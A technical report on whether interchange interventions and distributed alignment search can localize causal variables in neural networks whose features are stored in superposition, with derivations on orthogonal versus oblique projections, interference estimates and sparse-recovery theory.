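# Can linear subspace interventions localize variables stored in superposition?

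## Superposition, causal variables and the subspace swap

Much interpretability research tries to find where a trained neural network represents the intermediate results it uses to get from input to output. Suppose a network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs agree, meaning that both match or neither does. A researcher may guess that the network first computes whether the left pair matches, and look for the part of its internal state that carries this result. The usual test copies the suspected part from the network's run on one input into its run on another, then checks whether the output changes as the guess predicts. Since 2023, this part has very often been a linear subspace, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat sheet through the space of possible states. But networks appear to represent more properties than that space has dimensions. The directions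 that carry those properties then have to overlap, so it is not obvious that any subspace holds only one of them.

### States, features and superposition

At each layer, a network holds a list of d numbers called its *activation* or *state*, h. A language model holds one list per layer for every position in the text. In the small networks described below, d is 16, and in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, it is 4,096. Each number is called a "neuron". A single neuron often responds to several unrelated properties, so examining neurons individually rarely explains much. So researchers look at directions in the d-dimensional space instead.

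A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as "this text is in French". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the picture that much later work adopts. Feature i has a strength z_i and a direction a_i, and the state is the sum

h = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + … + z_m a_m,

or h = Az for short, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input. Only the last step, from strengths to state, has to be linear.

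A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions. In *superposition*, the number of features, m, is greater than d, so at least some of their directions overlap. Any attempt to read or change one feature then also picks up a bit of the others, an error called *interference*. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs and at most some small number k of the m features is active at a time. Two features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

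Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny model to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) as the last step. When the features were always active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same model never stores more features than it has dimensions, because interference always does more harm than an extra feature does good. With the ReLU, if only one feature is active and its neighbours point away from it, their false readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far these results carry over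 to large trained networks.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example that shows what the ReLU does. Two features, each either on (1) or off (0), are stored in a single number, h = z_1 − z_2. ReLU(h) reads the first feature and ReLU(−h) reads the second. This readout fails only when both features are on and cancel out. If each is on 1% of the time, independently, it accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best *linear* readout accounts for exactly half, however rare the features become. People often confuse *linear representation*, where a state is a linear sum of features, with *linear accessibility*, where a fixed linear probe can read those features back. The state in this example has the first property but lacks the second.

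Superposition is also easy to confuse with rotation. Suppose two features each lie along one neuron's axis, and we rotate both by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so reversing the rotation separates the features again. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition because the directions don't overlap. The swapping method described below is very good at undoing rotations, but it is much less clear whether it can handle overlap.

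### From features to causal variables

A *causal variable* is an intermediate quantity in an algorithm that someone proposes might explain a network's behaviour. It is part of a hypothesis about the network, whereas features are part of the network itself, so the two need not match one to one. One variable may be spread over many features. A variable for the month, for example, has twelve values, which are hard to keep apart along a single direction. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the month inside the language model Llama-3.1-8B as it answered questions like "what month is six months after August?" Their best subspace had eight dimensions, but eight was also the most they tried for months, so it may not be the variable's true size.

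The workhorse example in this literature is the *hierarchical equality* task, which comes from developmental and cognitive psychology. The input is four objects, and the correct output is

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4).

The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one does. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) give True, while (A, B, C, C) gives False.

The obvious algorithm has two causal variables: whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches. It computes both, then checks whether the two truth values are the same. Other algorithms could compute only the left match and do the rest in a single step, or copy the first object forward and do all the comparisons at the end. These algorithms all give the same output on every input, so testing the network's answers can't distinguish between them. This is why researchers intervene on its internal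 states.

### The swap

An *interchange intervention*, or swap, runs the network on a *base* input while replacing part of its state with the value that part has when the network runs on a *source* input. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) work through an example in *Causal Abstraction*, using hierarchical equality. In the base input (pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square), only the left pair matches, so the answer is False. In the source input (square, pentagon, triangle, triangle), only the right pair matches, so the answer is also False. The swap puts the source's value for "the right pair matches" into the base run. The algorithm then has True for both pairs, so it outputs True.

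Both inputs give False on their own, so a network that outputs True after the swap cannot simply have copied the source's answer. Patching the whole state would give False.

On the network's side, one has to decide which part of the state to replace. *Causal Abstraction* uses a network with hand-set weights in which four of the eight first-layer neurons handle the left pair and four handle the right, and replacing the right-hand four works every time. Trained networks rarely separate variables this cleanly. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of two hidden neurons that computes "p and q". The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers, and answers True if the total is above 1.8, which gives the correct answer for every input.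 Suppose p is false and q is true in the base, both are true in the source, and we swap the first neuron to try to swap p. The total is about 1.54, so the network answers False, but the algorithm, with p and q now both true, answers True. The first neuron therefore does not represent p by itself. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees before swapping, the first coordinate is exactly p and the swap works.

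Their method, *distributed alignment search* (DAS), learns that turn from data. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. DAS rotates the base state h_b and the source state h_s, replaces r chosen coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, and rotates the result back. If D is the diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the new state is

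h' = Rᵀ[DRh_s + (I − D)Rh_b],

which tidies up to

h' = h_b + P(h_s − h_b), with P = RᵀDR.

P is the orthogonal projection onto an r-dimensional subspace. The swap subtracts the base state from the source state, projects the difference onto the subspace, and adds the result to the base. The part of the base perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change. An orthogonal projection reads from the source along the same directions in which it writes to the base, which causes serious problems when the directions that encode different variables overlap.

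Each training step draws a base and a source, makes the substitution in the algorithm, and takes the resulting output as the target. It then makes the corresponding swap in the network using the current R, computes the cross-entropy loss between the network's output and the target, and updates R by gradient descent. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the choice of subspace changes. If the algorithm has two variables, each gets its own block of rotated coordinates, and some training examples swap both at once from two different sources.

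The score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same substitution. If every source is identical to its base, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions r, which in principle means training a separate rotation for every possible size. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed that step with *Boundless DAS*, which learns the size along with the rotation. It puts a movable boundary on each end of a variable's block of coordinates. Early in training the boundaries are soft, so a coordinate near the edge takes a blend of its base and source values, and gradient descent can move the boundary. The boundaries then gradually sharpen until each coordinate is either fully inside or fully outside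 the block. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of annealed mask.

Wu and colleagues tried this on Alpaca, which they asked to say yes only if a price fell between two given bounds. Alpaca got this right 85% of the time. Two hypotheses reached an IIA of at least 0.85. In one, the model checks the price against the lower bound, and in the other, it checks the price against both bounds separately. Two other hypotheses, one built on the midpoint of the range and one that combines both bounds in a single variable, peaked at around 0.72. A random rotation already scores about 0.60 on those two, so 0.72 is less impressive than it sounds, and an IIA means little without such a baseline.

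### What DAS found on hierarchical equality

For the original experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 1.92 million examples until they solved the task perfectly, including on objects they had never seen. Each object was a random vector. They then fitted rotations for each candidate algorithm, using 640,000 swap examples apiece. For the network with 16 neurons per layer, and eight dimensions per variable, the IIAs were these (the labels are balanced, so chance is 0.50):

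| Hypothesised algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left match and right match | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left match only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The top left cell shows the best-known result. In the first layer, the network behaves under every swap as though it held two separate truth values, one for each pair. Searching through blocks of unrotated neurons for the same two variables scored only 0.60, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest set of individual neurons scored 0.73. The 0.60 may be wrong, because the paper prints the same nine brute-force figures for this experiment and for a different one on the language model BERT, which looks like a copying error in one of them. By the second layer, linear swaps can barely isolate the variables.

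Subspace size also affects IIA. First-layer IIA was 0.88 with one dimension per variable and 0.97 with two, so even a true-or-false variable did not fit perfectly on a single line. At eight dimensions each, the two variables take up all 16 dimensions of the layer, leaving none for anything else the network might be storing.

These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs. Training scores can overstate how well a fit generalizes. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports a DAS fit on 16 examples that reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on new ones, and the paper then used 128 examples. Overfitting is much less of a risk with 640,000 pairs, and a replication found the same pattern. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with a new network of the same width and scored it on held-out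 pairs. With orthogonal maps, both algorithms involving a match again lost much of their IIA in the deepest layer, though the decline disappeared when the map was allowed to be nonlinear.

Researchers have since applied DAS to much larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, Feucht and colleagues swapped the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and got "December". The swap worked almost every time just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, but the IIA for the month fell by about 80 points just after it, which suggests that the block uses up the month in computing the answer.

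### Where superposition gets in the way

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) states the working hypothesis of DAS, which is that some transformation turns the state into a vector of "orthogonal subspaces encoding interpretable variables". *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that under superposition there can be more concepts than dimensions, in which case the concepts cannot all sit in orthogonal directions. The DAS hypothesis therefore cannot hold for every variable in such a state.

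*Causal Abstraction* says that if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, rotations should be enough. This is true for a rotated set of perpendicular features, as in the 20-degree network, but it does not follow for features in superposition. The representation is still linear, since the state is a linear sum, h = Az. But a rotation preserves angles, so no choice of R can move two overlapping directions onto separate axes.

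Training a separate rotation for each variable, as Feucht and colleagues do, only partly relaxes the orthogonality requirement. Separately learned subspaces can overlap, but each swap still preserves only what is perpendicular to its own subspace. If another variable has a component inside that subspace, the swap replaces that component too.

This is consistent with the perfect score on hierarchical equality. That hypothesis has only two variables, and two perpendicular blocks of eight dimensions fit exactly into a layer of 16. The result shows that DAS can find distributed variables when the layer has room for them, but the experiment did not test layers too small to hold every variable in its own perpendicular subspace.

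Subspace swaps could still work in principle despite superposition. They require separate perpendicular directions only for the few variables in one algorithm, on the inputs of one task, rather than for every feature. Those variables may be nearly perpendicular to each other, or the features they overlap with may be inactive on the test inputs. Whether this is enough depends on the geometry and on the criterion for success.

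### What a successful swap has to do

To localize a variable, a swap should change that variable to its value on the source, leave the network's other variables at their values on the base, and act through the mechanism the network uses when there is no intervention.

IIA tests the first condition fairly directly, but it tests the second only where the output depends on it. If swapping the left match also scrambled the right match, many answers would be wrong and IIA would drop. But if the swap scrambled, for example, the network's record of which shapes it saw, the answer to this task would not change and IIA would stay at 1.

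The third condition is the hardest to meet because a swap can produce the right output for the wrong reason. Geiger and colleagues found a warning sign of this in 2023, when they ran DAS on random, untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise IIA at all in small networks, but it could in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took the result as reassurance that DAS does not create behaviour from random structure. That seems generous for the wide networks, which had learned nothing and so had no variable to find.

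In their experiment on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, DAS found a 256-dimensional subspace for the variable "the first word entails the second" (as "dog" entails "mammal"), with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside that subspace with a second rotation and found that it split almost perfectly, at 0.98, into the identities of the two words. So the subspace held the two words, and the network could still work out the relation between them later. The same check on the left match in hierarchical equality gave 0.51, no better than chance, so there the network does seem to hold the relation itself. The initial swaps had looked equally good in both cases.

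Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale. A claim near the bottom is that some decoder can read the feature from the state. The fifth step is that intervening on the feature moves behaviour "through the claimed pathway", and the sixth is that the account correctly predicts the effects of interventions it wasn't fitted to. Because DAS chooses its subspace to produce the right output, a high IIA shows that behaviour moved, but not that it moved through the claimed pathway. Showing that requires other evidence, such as measurements of what the later layers do with the swapped state, or swaps on tasks that weren't used in training.

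## What an orthogonal swap does when feature directions overlap

The feature directions, and which features differ between the base and the source, determine whether a subspace swap can change one feature in a network's state and leave every other feature at its base value. The derivation below is this report's own and uses only ordinary linear algebra.

### When a swap is exact

Start from the sum of features, h = Az. Write Δ_j for the change in the strength of feature j from the base to the source. The two states then differ by the sum of all the terms Δ_j a_j, and the swap becomes

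h' = h_b + P(Δ_1 a_1 + Δ_2 a_2 + … + Δ_m a_m).

If feature 1 is the target, the intended state is h_b + Δ_1 a_1. The swap produces this state only if P leaves Δ_1 a_1 unchanged and maps the rest of the bracket to zero.

An orthogonal P keeps what lies in its subspace and deletes what is perpendicular to it. To swap feature 1 alone, P has to keep the change along a_1 and delete the combined change in all the other features, so these two changes must be perpendicular on every pair where feature 1 changes. If the other features vary freely from pair to pair, a_1 must be perpendicular to the direction of each one that varies. Projecting onto the line through a_1 then works perfectly. If a_1 overlaps with any of those directions, no subspace of any size works on every pair, and training DAS for longer won't help. When several features carry the variable, each of their directions has to meet the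 same condition.

The trouble comes from reading and writing along the same directions, which an oblique projection need not do. As *NObSP* (2026) describes it, an oblique projection moves a vector parallel to a reference subspace until it reaches the target subspace. Anything in the reference subspace goes to zero, even if it overlaps with the target. For a single feature, the projection is

P = a_1 wᵀ, with w·a_1 = 1 and w·a_j = 0 for every other feature j that varies.

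This edit reads the change along w and writes it along a_1. A suitable w exists exactly when a_1 lies outside the span of the other varying directions, meaning that no weighted sum of them equals a_1. Subtracting from a_1 its orthogonal projection onto that span and rescaling the remainder gives w. This condition is much easier to meet than perpendicularity. In 4,096 dimensions, 400 random directions will almost certainly satisfy it, although hardly any two of them will be exactly perpendicular.

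The drawback is that w gets longer as a_1 gets closer to the span of the other feature directions, and a longer w amplifies anything in the state that isn't one of the modelled features. With n other random directions in d dimensions, the length of w is about 1/√(1 − n/d). For d = 4,096, that is 1.05 at n = 400 and 6.5 at n = 4,000.

Geiger and colleagues' formal definition of DAS allows oblique swaps, because R can be any invertible function and an invertible matrix that isn't a rotation would produce an oblique projection. They then restricted R to rotations, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* uses the same restriction.

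The same problem arises when erasing concepts from a network's states. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for changing the states as little as possible so that no linear classifier can detect a concept. The resulting eraser is generally an oblique projection. Earlier work had assumed that an orthogonal projection would be best because it moves each point to the nearest point in a given subspace. If the features are uncorrelated and their directions are linearly independent, the formula implies that LEACE reads along exactly the w defined above. It computes w from the covariance of the states and from labels for the one concept, without needing the other feature directions. The same w would also work for a swap.

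Oblique projections also fail once more than d features vary. If the directions are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, then the directions other than a_1 span the whole space, and only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them. No fixed linear edit is exact in this case, even one that applies different matrices to the base and the source.

Shi and colleagues give lower bounds on the error of a fixed linear readout. Suppose n features vary independently with the same variance, along unit-length directions in d dimensions, with n > d. Reading each feature along its own direction leaves a total squared error of at least n(n − d)/d, in units of that variance. Choosing the read directions separately lowers the minimum to n − d. With 8,192 features in 4,096 dimensions, the first method does no better on average than guessing each feature's mean, and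 the second fails to recover at least half of the variance.

The remaining option is to let the edit depend on the input. If at most k features are active on any input, at most 2k differ between a base and a source. If a_1 lies outside the span of the other directions for those features, an oblique projection built for them is exact for that pair. Another pair may need a different projection, so the edit as a whole is nonlinear. It also requires knowing which features are active on each input, called the support. Finding the support may be possible, since Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that sparse features can remain recoverable from the compressed state under suitable conditions.

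### Narrow and broad test data

These conditions apply only to features whose strength differs between the base and the source. Any other feature has Δ_j = 0 and drops out of the sum, however much its direction overlaps with a_1. So swapping the same subspace in the same network can be exact on a narrow dataset and wrong on a broader one.

For example, suppose every prompt is in English. A feature for "this text is in French" never changes, so the learned subspace could contain half of that feature's direction without affecting any swap. If someone then adds French prompts, swapping a French source into an English base will also transfer part of the French feature. DAS can't prevent this, because features that never vary in the training pairs don't affect the gradient.

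Elhage and colleagues trained a toy model that shows how this could arise even without careless data selection. The model stored 20 features in ten dimensions. The features came in two sets of ten, and all the features in a set switched on and off together, with independent strengths. Each set had its own ten nearly perpendicular directions, so both sets used the same ten dimensions. On inputs from one set, there is almost no superposition, and an orthogonal swap is nearly exact. But if a single feature from the other set also varies, eleven directions must share ten dimensions, and no fixed linear edit can be exact for all of them.

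Elhage and colleagues suggested that if real networks behave this way, researchers could treat some sub-distributions as free of superposition and use simpler linear methods there. This is a decent argument for running DAS on one narrow task, but not a reason to expect the subspace to work on other tasks.

### Three features in a plane

The smallest example with a real choice of subspace has three features in two dimensions, with unit directions 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues describe this triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features. Shi and colleagues show that if only one feature is active, a readout that takes the dot product with each direction and applies a ReLU recovers all three strengths exactly.

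Let the base be a_2 and the source be a_1, so each has one feature at strength 1. Swapping in feature 1 from the source should leave both features on, so the intended state is a_1 + a_2. The table lists the readouts before the ReLU.

| State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, a_2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Source, a_1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| After a swap along a_1 | 1 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
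| Intended state, a_1 + a_2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The swap reduces feature 2's readout from 1 to 0.25. The base's component along a_1 is −0.5 only because feature 2 overlaps with feature 1, but the swap replaces it with the source's 1 as if it were part of feature 1's value. The swap therefore adds 1.5 times a_1, whereas the intended edit adds only a_1.

The swap accounts for only 0.25 of the 0.75 drop in feature 2's reading. The other 0.5 would occur even under a perfect edit, because features 1 and 2 each read only 0.5 in the intended state. This network represents the pair poorly, which adds little to its training loss if the two features rarely occur together.

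Tilting the swap's line by 15 degrees from a_1 towards a_2 works better on this pair. The readouts become 0.68, 0.68 and −1.37. The resulting state is the intended one scaled up by 1.37, and no orthogonal swap gets closer to the intended state. But with a_3 as the base, the same line gives readouts of 1.12, −0.93 and −0.18. Feature 3 should have stayed on, and the ReLU sets its readout to zero. A search run only on pairs involving features 1 and 2 could easily settle on this line.

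An oblique projection that reads along a direction at right angles to a_2 and writes along a_1 edits the original pair exactly. But that read direction has a dot product of −1 with a_3, so when a_3 is the base, the edit adds 2a_1 and sets feature 3's readout to zero. Reading at right angles to a_3 instead makes the edit exact for the second pair but no longer for the first. Each pair has a different exact edit, so choosing the right one requires knowing which features are on.

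Sometimes nobody can tell from the state which features are on. If all three are on at equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the state is identical to the one with no features on.

### How large the error is in high dimensions

In the thousands of dimensions of a language model, most pairs of directions overlap far less than in the triangle. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a typical dot product of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for d = 4,096, the width of Alpaca. One overlap of that size has little effect, but every feature that differs between the base and the source contributes to the swap.

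For a swap along a_1, the amount of a_1 added to the state is

Δ_1 + (the sum over all other features of Δ_j times a_j·a_1).

The second term is the interference. If n other features each change by plus or minus 1, the interference is a sum of n random terms. Each term has mean zero and variance 1/d, so the sum has standard deviation √(n/d). For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 0.10 at n = 40 and 0.31 at n = 400, compared with an intended change of 1. In a layer of 16 neurons, it is 0.5 with only four other features.

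*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the readouts for a single state with k active features of strength 1 and random Gaussian directions. The readout of an inactive feature is noise with a standard deviation close to √(k/d). A swap involves two states, so if they share no active features, n is roughly 2k and the two estimates agree.

In this setting, almost all the error is in feature 1. Its strength is off by 0.31, while the readout of any other feature is off by only about 0.31 × 0.016, or 0.005. None of these errors comes close to the near-erasure in the triangle.

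Swapping a larger subspace causes more error. If the swap replaces an r-dimensional subspace that is random relative to the other features, the error vector has a typical length of √(nr/d). With r = 8 and n = 400, that is 0.88, almost as long as the feature being swapped. The swap also moves each unrelated feature a fraction r/d of the way from its base value to its source value, on average. That fraction would be a third for the 256-dimensional subspace in BERT's 768-dimensional state, and half for eight dimensions out of 16. DAS subspaces aren't random, because training probably steers them away from features that affect the output on the training pairs, but not from other features.

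The estimate also assumes that the overlaps have random signs. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that interference behaves like noise only when features are sparse and weakly correlated. A network can arrange correlated features so that their overlaps reinforce each other, which helps it reconstruct them but could make a swap much less accurate. In the extreme case where 400 features changed together and each contributed 1/64 with the same sign, the interference would be 6.25, compared with 0.31 for random signs.

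Choosing the feature directions more carefully wouldn't remove the random part of their overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses sphere-packing bounds to show that, at practical network widths, the best possible placement has essentially the same pairwise overlap as random placement.

### Why IIA hides errors of this size

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) compares the network's answers rather than its internal states. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), for example, computes it only from which token the network outputs. A swap that leaves the right answer barely ahead therefore counts as much as one that reproduces the intended state exactly.

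A simple model shows that IIA can stay high despite interference. Suppose the later layers recover the strength of feature 1 perfectly and answer True if it is above 0.5. A swap should set it to 1, but interference adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation √(n/d). With n = 40 changing features in 4,096 dimensions, the noise would have to exceed five standard deviations to change the answer, so IIA is 1.00 on any dataset of practical size. At n = 400, the answer is still right about 95% of the time. IIA would fall to 0.85, the IIA of Wu and colleagues' two better hypotheses about Alpaca, only when about 950 features changed.

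Real networks may tolerate the error from a swap even better. A network in superposition has to cope with interference on every ordinary input, and *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that computing in superposition requires some way of correcting it. After a swap along a_1, the state's dot product with a_1 is exactly what it was on the source input, interference included, and the network could already handle that input. Later layers could then correct the swapped state and give the right answer even if the swap changed other features. Detecting such changes would require comparing the full output probabilities or measuring those features directly.

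### Training features to be nearly orthogonal

Another response to interference is to change the network so its features overlap less. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) did this with language models and derived a bound on how far overlap can distort an intervention.

Their theory considers adding an amount δ to one feature's strength. In the ideal case, the output probabilities depend on the true strengths z through a matrix B, followed by a softmax. The model instead has to read the strengths back from the state by taking dot products with the feature directions, so its output includes interference. Assume unit-length directions and k features active at random, with independent strengths of mean zero and variance σ². Averaged over which feature receives the change, the expected squared distance between the ideal and actual output probabilities is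 then at most

½ ‖B‖² (m − 1) μ (kσ² + δ²).

Here μ is the mean squared dot product between two different feature directions, and ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector. The kσ² term comes from reading the features that were already active, and would be there without any intervention. The δ² term comes from the intervention. Both terms shrink as the feature directions get closer to orthogonal.

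The bound is a weak guarantee. Miller and colleagues' main experiment used 65,536 directions in a state of 2,304 dimensions. For that many unit directions, the lower bound on total overlap that Shi and colleagues review implies that (m − 1)μ is at least 27. With k = 20 and both σ and δ equal to 1, the whole expression exceeds 2, the largest possible squared distance between two probability distributions, unless ‖B‖ is below about 0.08. The bound also covers only this linear readout. Miller and colleagues tested it numerically with 12 features in eight dimensions and found that less overlap gave a smaller error, though the bound was not tight.

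For the main experiment they used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Theirs kept the 20 strongest directions for each state. They took an SAE that others had trained and fine-tuned it on a set of mathematics problems, adding a penalty to its loss:

λ × (the sum of squared dot products between pairs of different directions).

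To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly drawn directions at each training step. They then froze the directions, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of the 26-layer model Gemma 2 2B so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the model around it. They compared three penalty strengths with no penalty.

To test swapping first names, Miller and colleagues found 12 SAE features for male names and put each name into 30 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They then switched off the feature for the name in the problem and switched on each of the other 11 in turn, which gives 3,960 swaps. The SAE first infers which features are active, so the edit depends on the support and is not a fixed projection.

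The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty. Maths accuracy did not change significantly, either after the swaps or on the ordinary GSM8K test. The old name was easy to remove from every version of Gemma, so the penalty helped by making the new name appear more often. In one case, replacing "Mike" with a feature for aquariums led the model to write about Aquaman, and it still got the sum right.

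Other measurements are less clear. Miller and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the original wording survived a name swap. Recall rose from 0.763 without the penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the two weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. The divergence between the SAE features used before and after the swap also improved slightly with the strongest penalty and worsened with the weaker ones. Collateral change therefore does not appear to fall steadily as overlap decreases.

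Swaps between animals also gave a mixed result. The new animal appeared 90.6% of the time without the penalty and 93.4% with the strongest penalty, which Miller and colleagues call comparable, but accuracy on the maths after the swap rose from 62.8% to 72.5%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model with an SAE of 14,336 directions placed later in the network, stronger penalties again made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the old name more reliably.

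It isn't obvious why the penalty works. It can't reduce overlap much below the level of random directions, because the smallest possible mean squared overlap for 65,536 unit directions in 2,304 dimensions is only 3.5% lower. More likely it breaks up groups of similar directions, since the SAE without the penalty had the most overlap of the four. Some of the improvement may also come from having fewer features to interfere with, since the SAE with the strongest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the one without it.

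Swapping names was also an easy test in one respect. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, changing the subject of a maths problem doesn't change the answer, so the test didn't involve a variable that the calculation depends on. Their method also retrains Gemma before intervening on it. That may help build models that are easier to edit, but a cleaner swap in the retrained Gemma doesn't locate a variable in the original.

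## What sparse recovery theory says about reading overlapping features

When more than d overlapping features vary, no fixed linear edit can change one of them exactly, but an edit that depends on which features are on might. Such an edit requires working out which features are on from the state alone. Mathematicians have studied that problem since the 2000s under the name *compressed sensing*, mostly for images and signals. For instance, an MRI scanner can take far fewer measurements than its image has pixels, because the image is sparse in a suitable basis. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, report that this cuts scanning time by a factor of six or more in some cases.

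### Recovering many strengths from few numbers

The equation h = Az gives d equations for m unknown strengths. If m is greater than d, infinitely many choices of z fit the same state. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. If we know which k features are on, only k unknowns remain, and we can solve for them with ordinary algebra as long as their directions are linearly independent. The hard part is finding the support, the set of features that are on. With 100 features on out of a million, there are about 10^442 possible supports.

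Two different sparse explanations, z and z', fit the same state only if A(z − z') = 0. Each has at most k nonzero strengths, so their difference has at most 2k. The sparse explanation is therefore unique if no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out. For directions in general position, d = 2k is enough. But if some combination almost cancels out, even very little noise can make one explanation look like the other.

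Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, introduced a measure of how far a set of directions is from this kind of failure. The *restricted isometry constant* δ_s is the smallest number for which

(1 − δ_s)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖x‖²

holds for every x with at most s nonzero entries. A has the *restricted isometry property* if δ_s is small. Any s of its directions then behave almost like perpendicular unit vectors, even though all m of them together cannot. If δ_2k is below 1, every k-sparse explanation is unique.

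The three directions in the earlier triangle have pairwise dot products of −0.5, so δ_2 is 0.5 and a single active feature is always identifiable. But the directions sum to zero, so δ_3 is 1 and the guarantee fails for two active features.

### How l1 minimisation finds the answer

Finding the explanation with the fewest nonzero strengths is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. The standard alternative is *l1 minimisation*, which picks the z with the smallest |z_1| + … + |z_m| among all z that satisfy Az = h. This is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

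The sparse explanation z often has the smallest total. Any other explanation has the form z + v, where Av = 0. Adding v lowers the total on the k active features by at most the size of v there, but raises the total on the inactive features by the full size of v there. So if every such v has more than half of its total size outside every set of k features, the true z always has the smallest total. Bandeira and colleagues call this condition the *null space property*.

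In the triangle, the three directions cancel only in equal amounts, so every set of strengths that produces a given state comes from adding the same number to all three true strengths. The sum of the absolute strengths is smallest when the middle strength is zero, so l1 minimisation subtracts the median from all three. If one feature is on, the median is 0 and the method recovers the true strengths. If two features are on at strength 1, the median is 1 and the method wrongly replaces the two features at +1 with the third at −1.

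If strengths cannot be negative, the method subtracts the smallest strength instead, which is zero whenever at least one feature is off. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. Colours that mix at most two of them all have different points in the plane, but a medium salmon, which needs all three, has the same point as a dark red.

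This also resolves a problem from the swap example. When features 1 and 2 are both on in the triangle, the dot products with the three features are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Multiplying these by 2/3 gives one set of strengths that fits the state. Subtracting the smallest of these strengths, −2/3, from each gives the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0. The operation is nonlinear because the number to subtract depends on the input.

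For random directions, some d of order k log(m/k) is enough to make recovery unlikely to fail for any support. The chance of failure for a given support falls exponentially with d, and the number of supports is at most about (2.72m/k)^k, whose logarithm is k ln(m/k) + k. *Derandomizing compressed sensing with combinatorial design* (2018) gives a compact proof for Gaussian directions, showing that, with probability exponentially close to 1, a single random draw works for every k-sparse input.

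The constants in such proofs are often very pessimistic. With half as many measurements as unknowns, Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery only when at most 0.023% of the unknowns were nonzero, but in their experiments recovery worked with up to about 17% nonzero. Later work relaxed the conditions. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) cites results showing that exact recovery is guaranteed when δ_2k is below 0.472 and can fail when δ_2k is 0.707 or above.

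### The cost of a fixed linear decoder

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much of this advantage remains if the decoder must be linear. A linear decoder has a *probe* b_i for each feature and estimates the feature's strength as b_i·h. Garg and colleagues required a single set of probes to read every feature with an error below ε on every k-sparse input with strengths between −1 and 1, and looked for the smallest d at which some choice of directions and probes achieves this.

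Suppose a model represents m features in d dimensions, with at most k features active at once. Linear decoding has been proved to work with d of order k² log m, and to require d of order at least (k²/log k) log(m/k). For a fixed k, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so linear decoding does not rule out superposition. But doubling k roughly quadruples the number of dimensions required, whereas with l1 minimisation the number roughly doubles.

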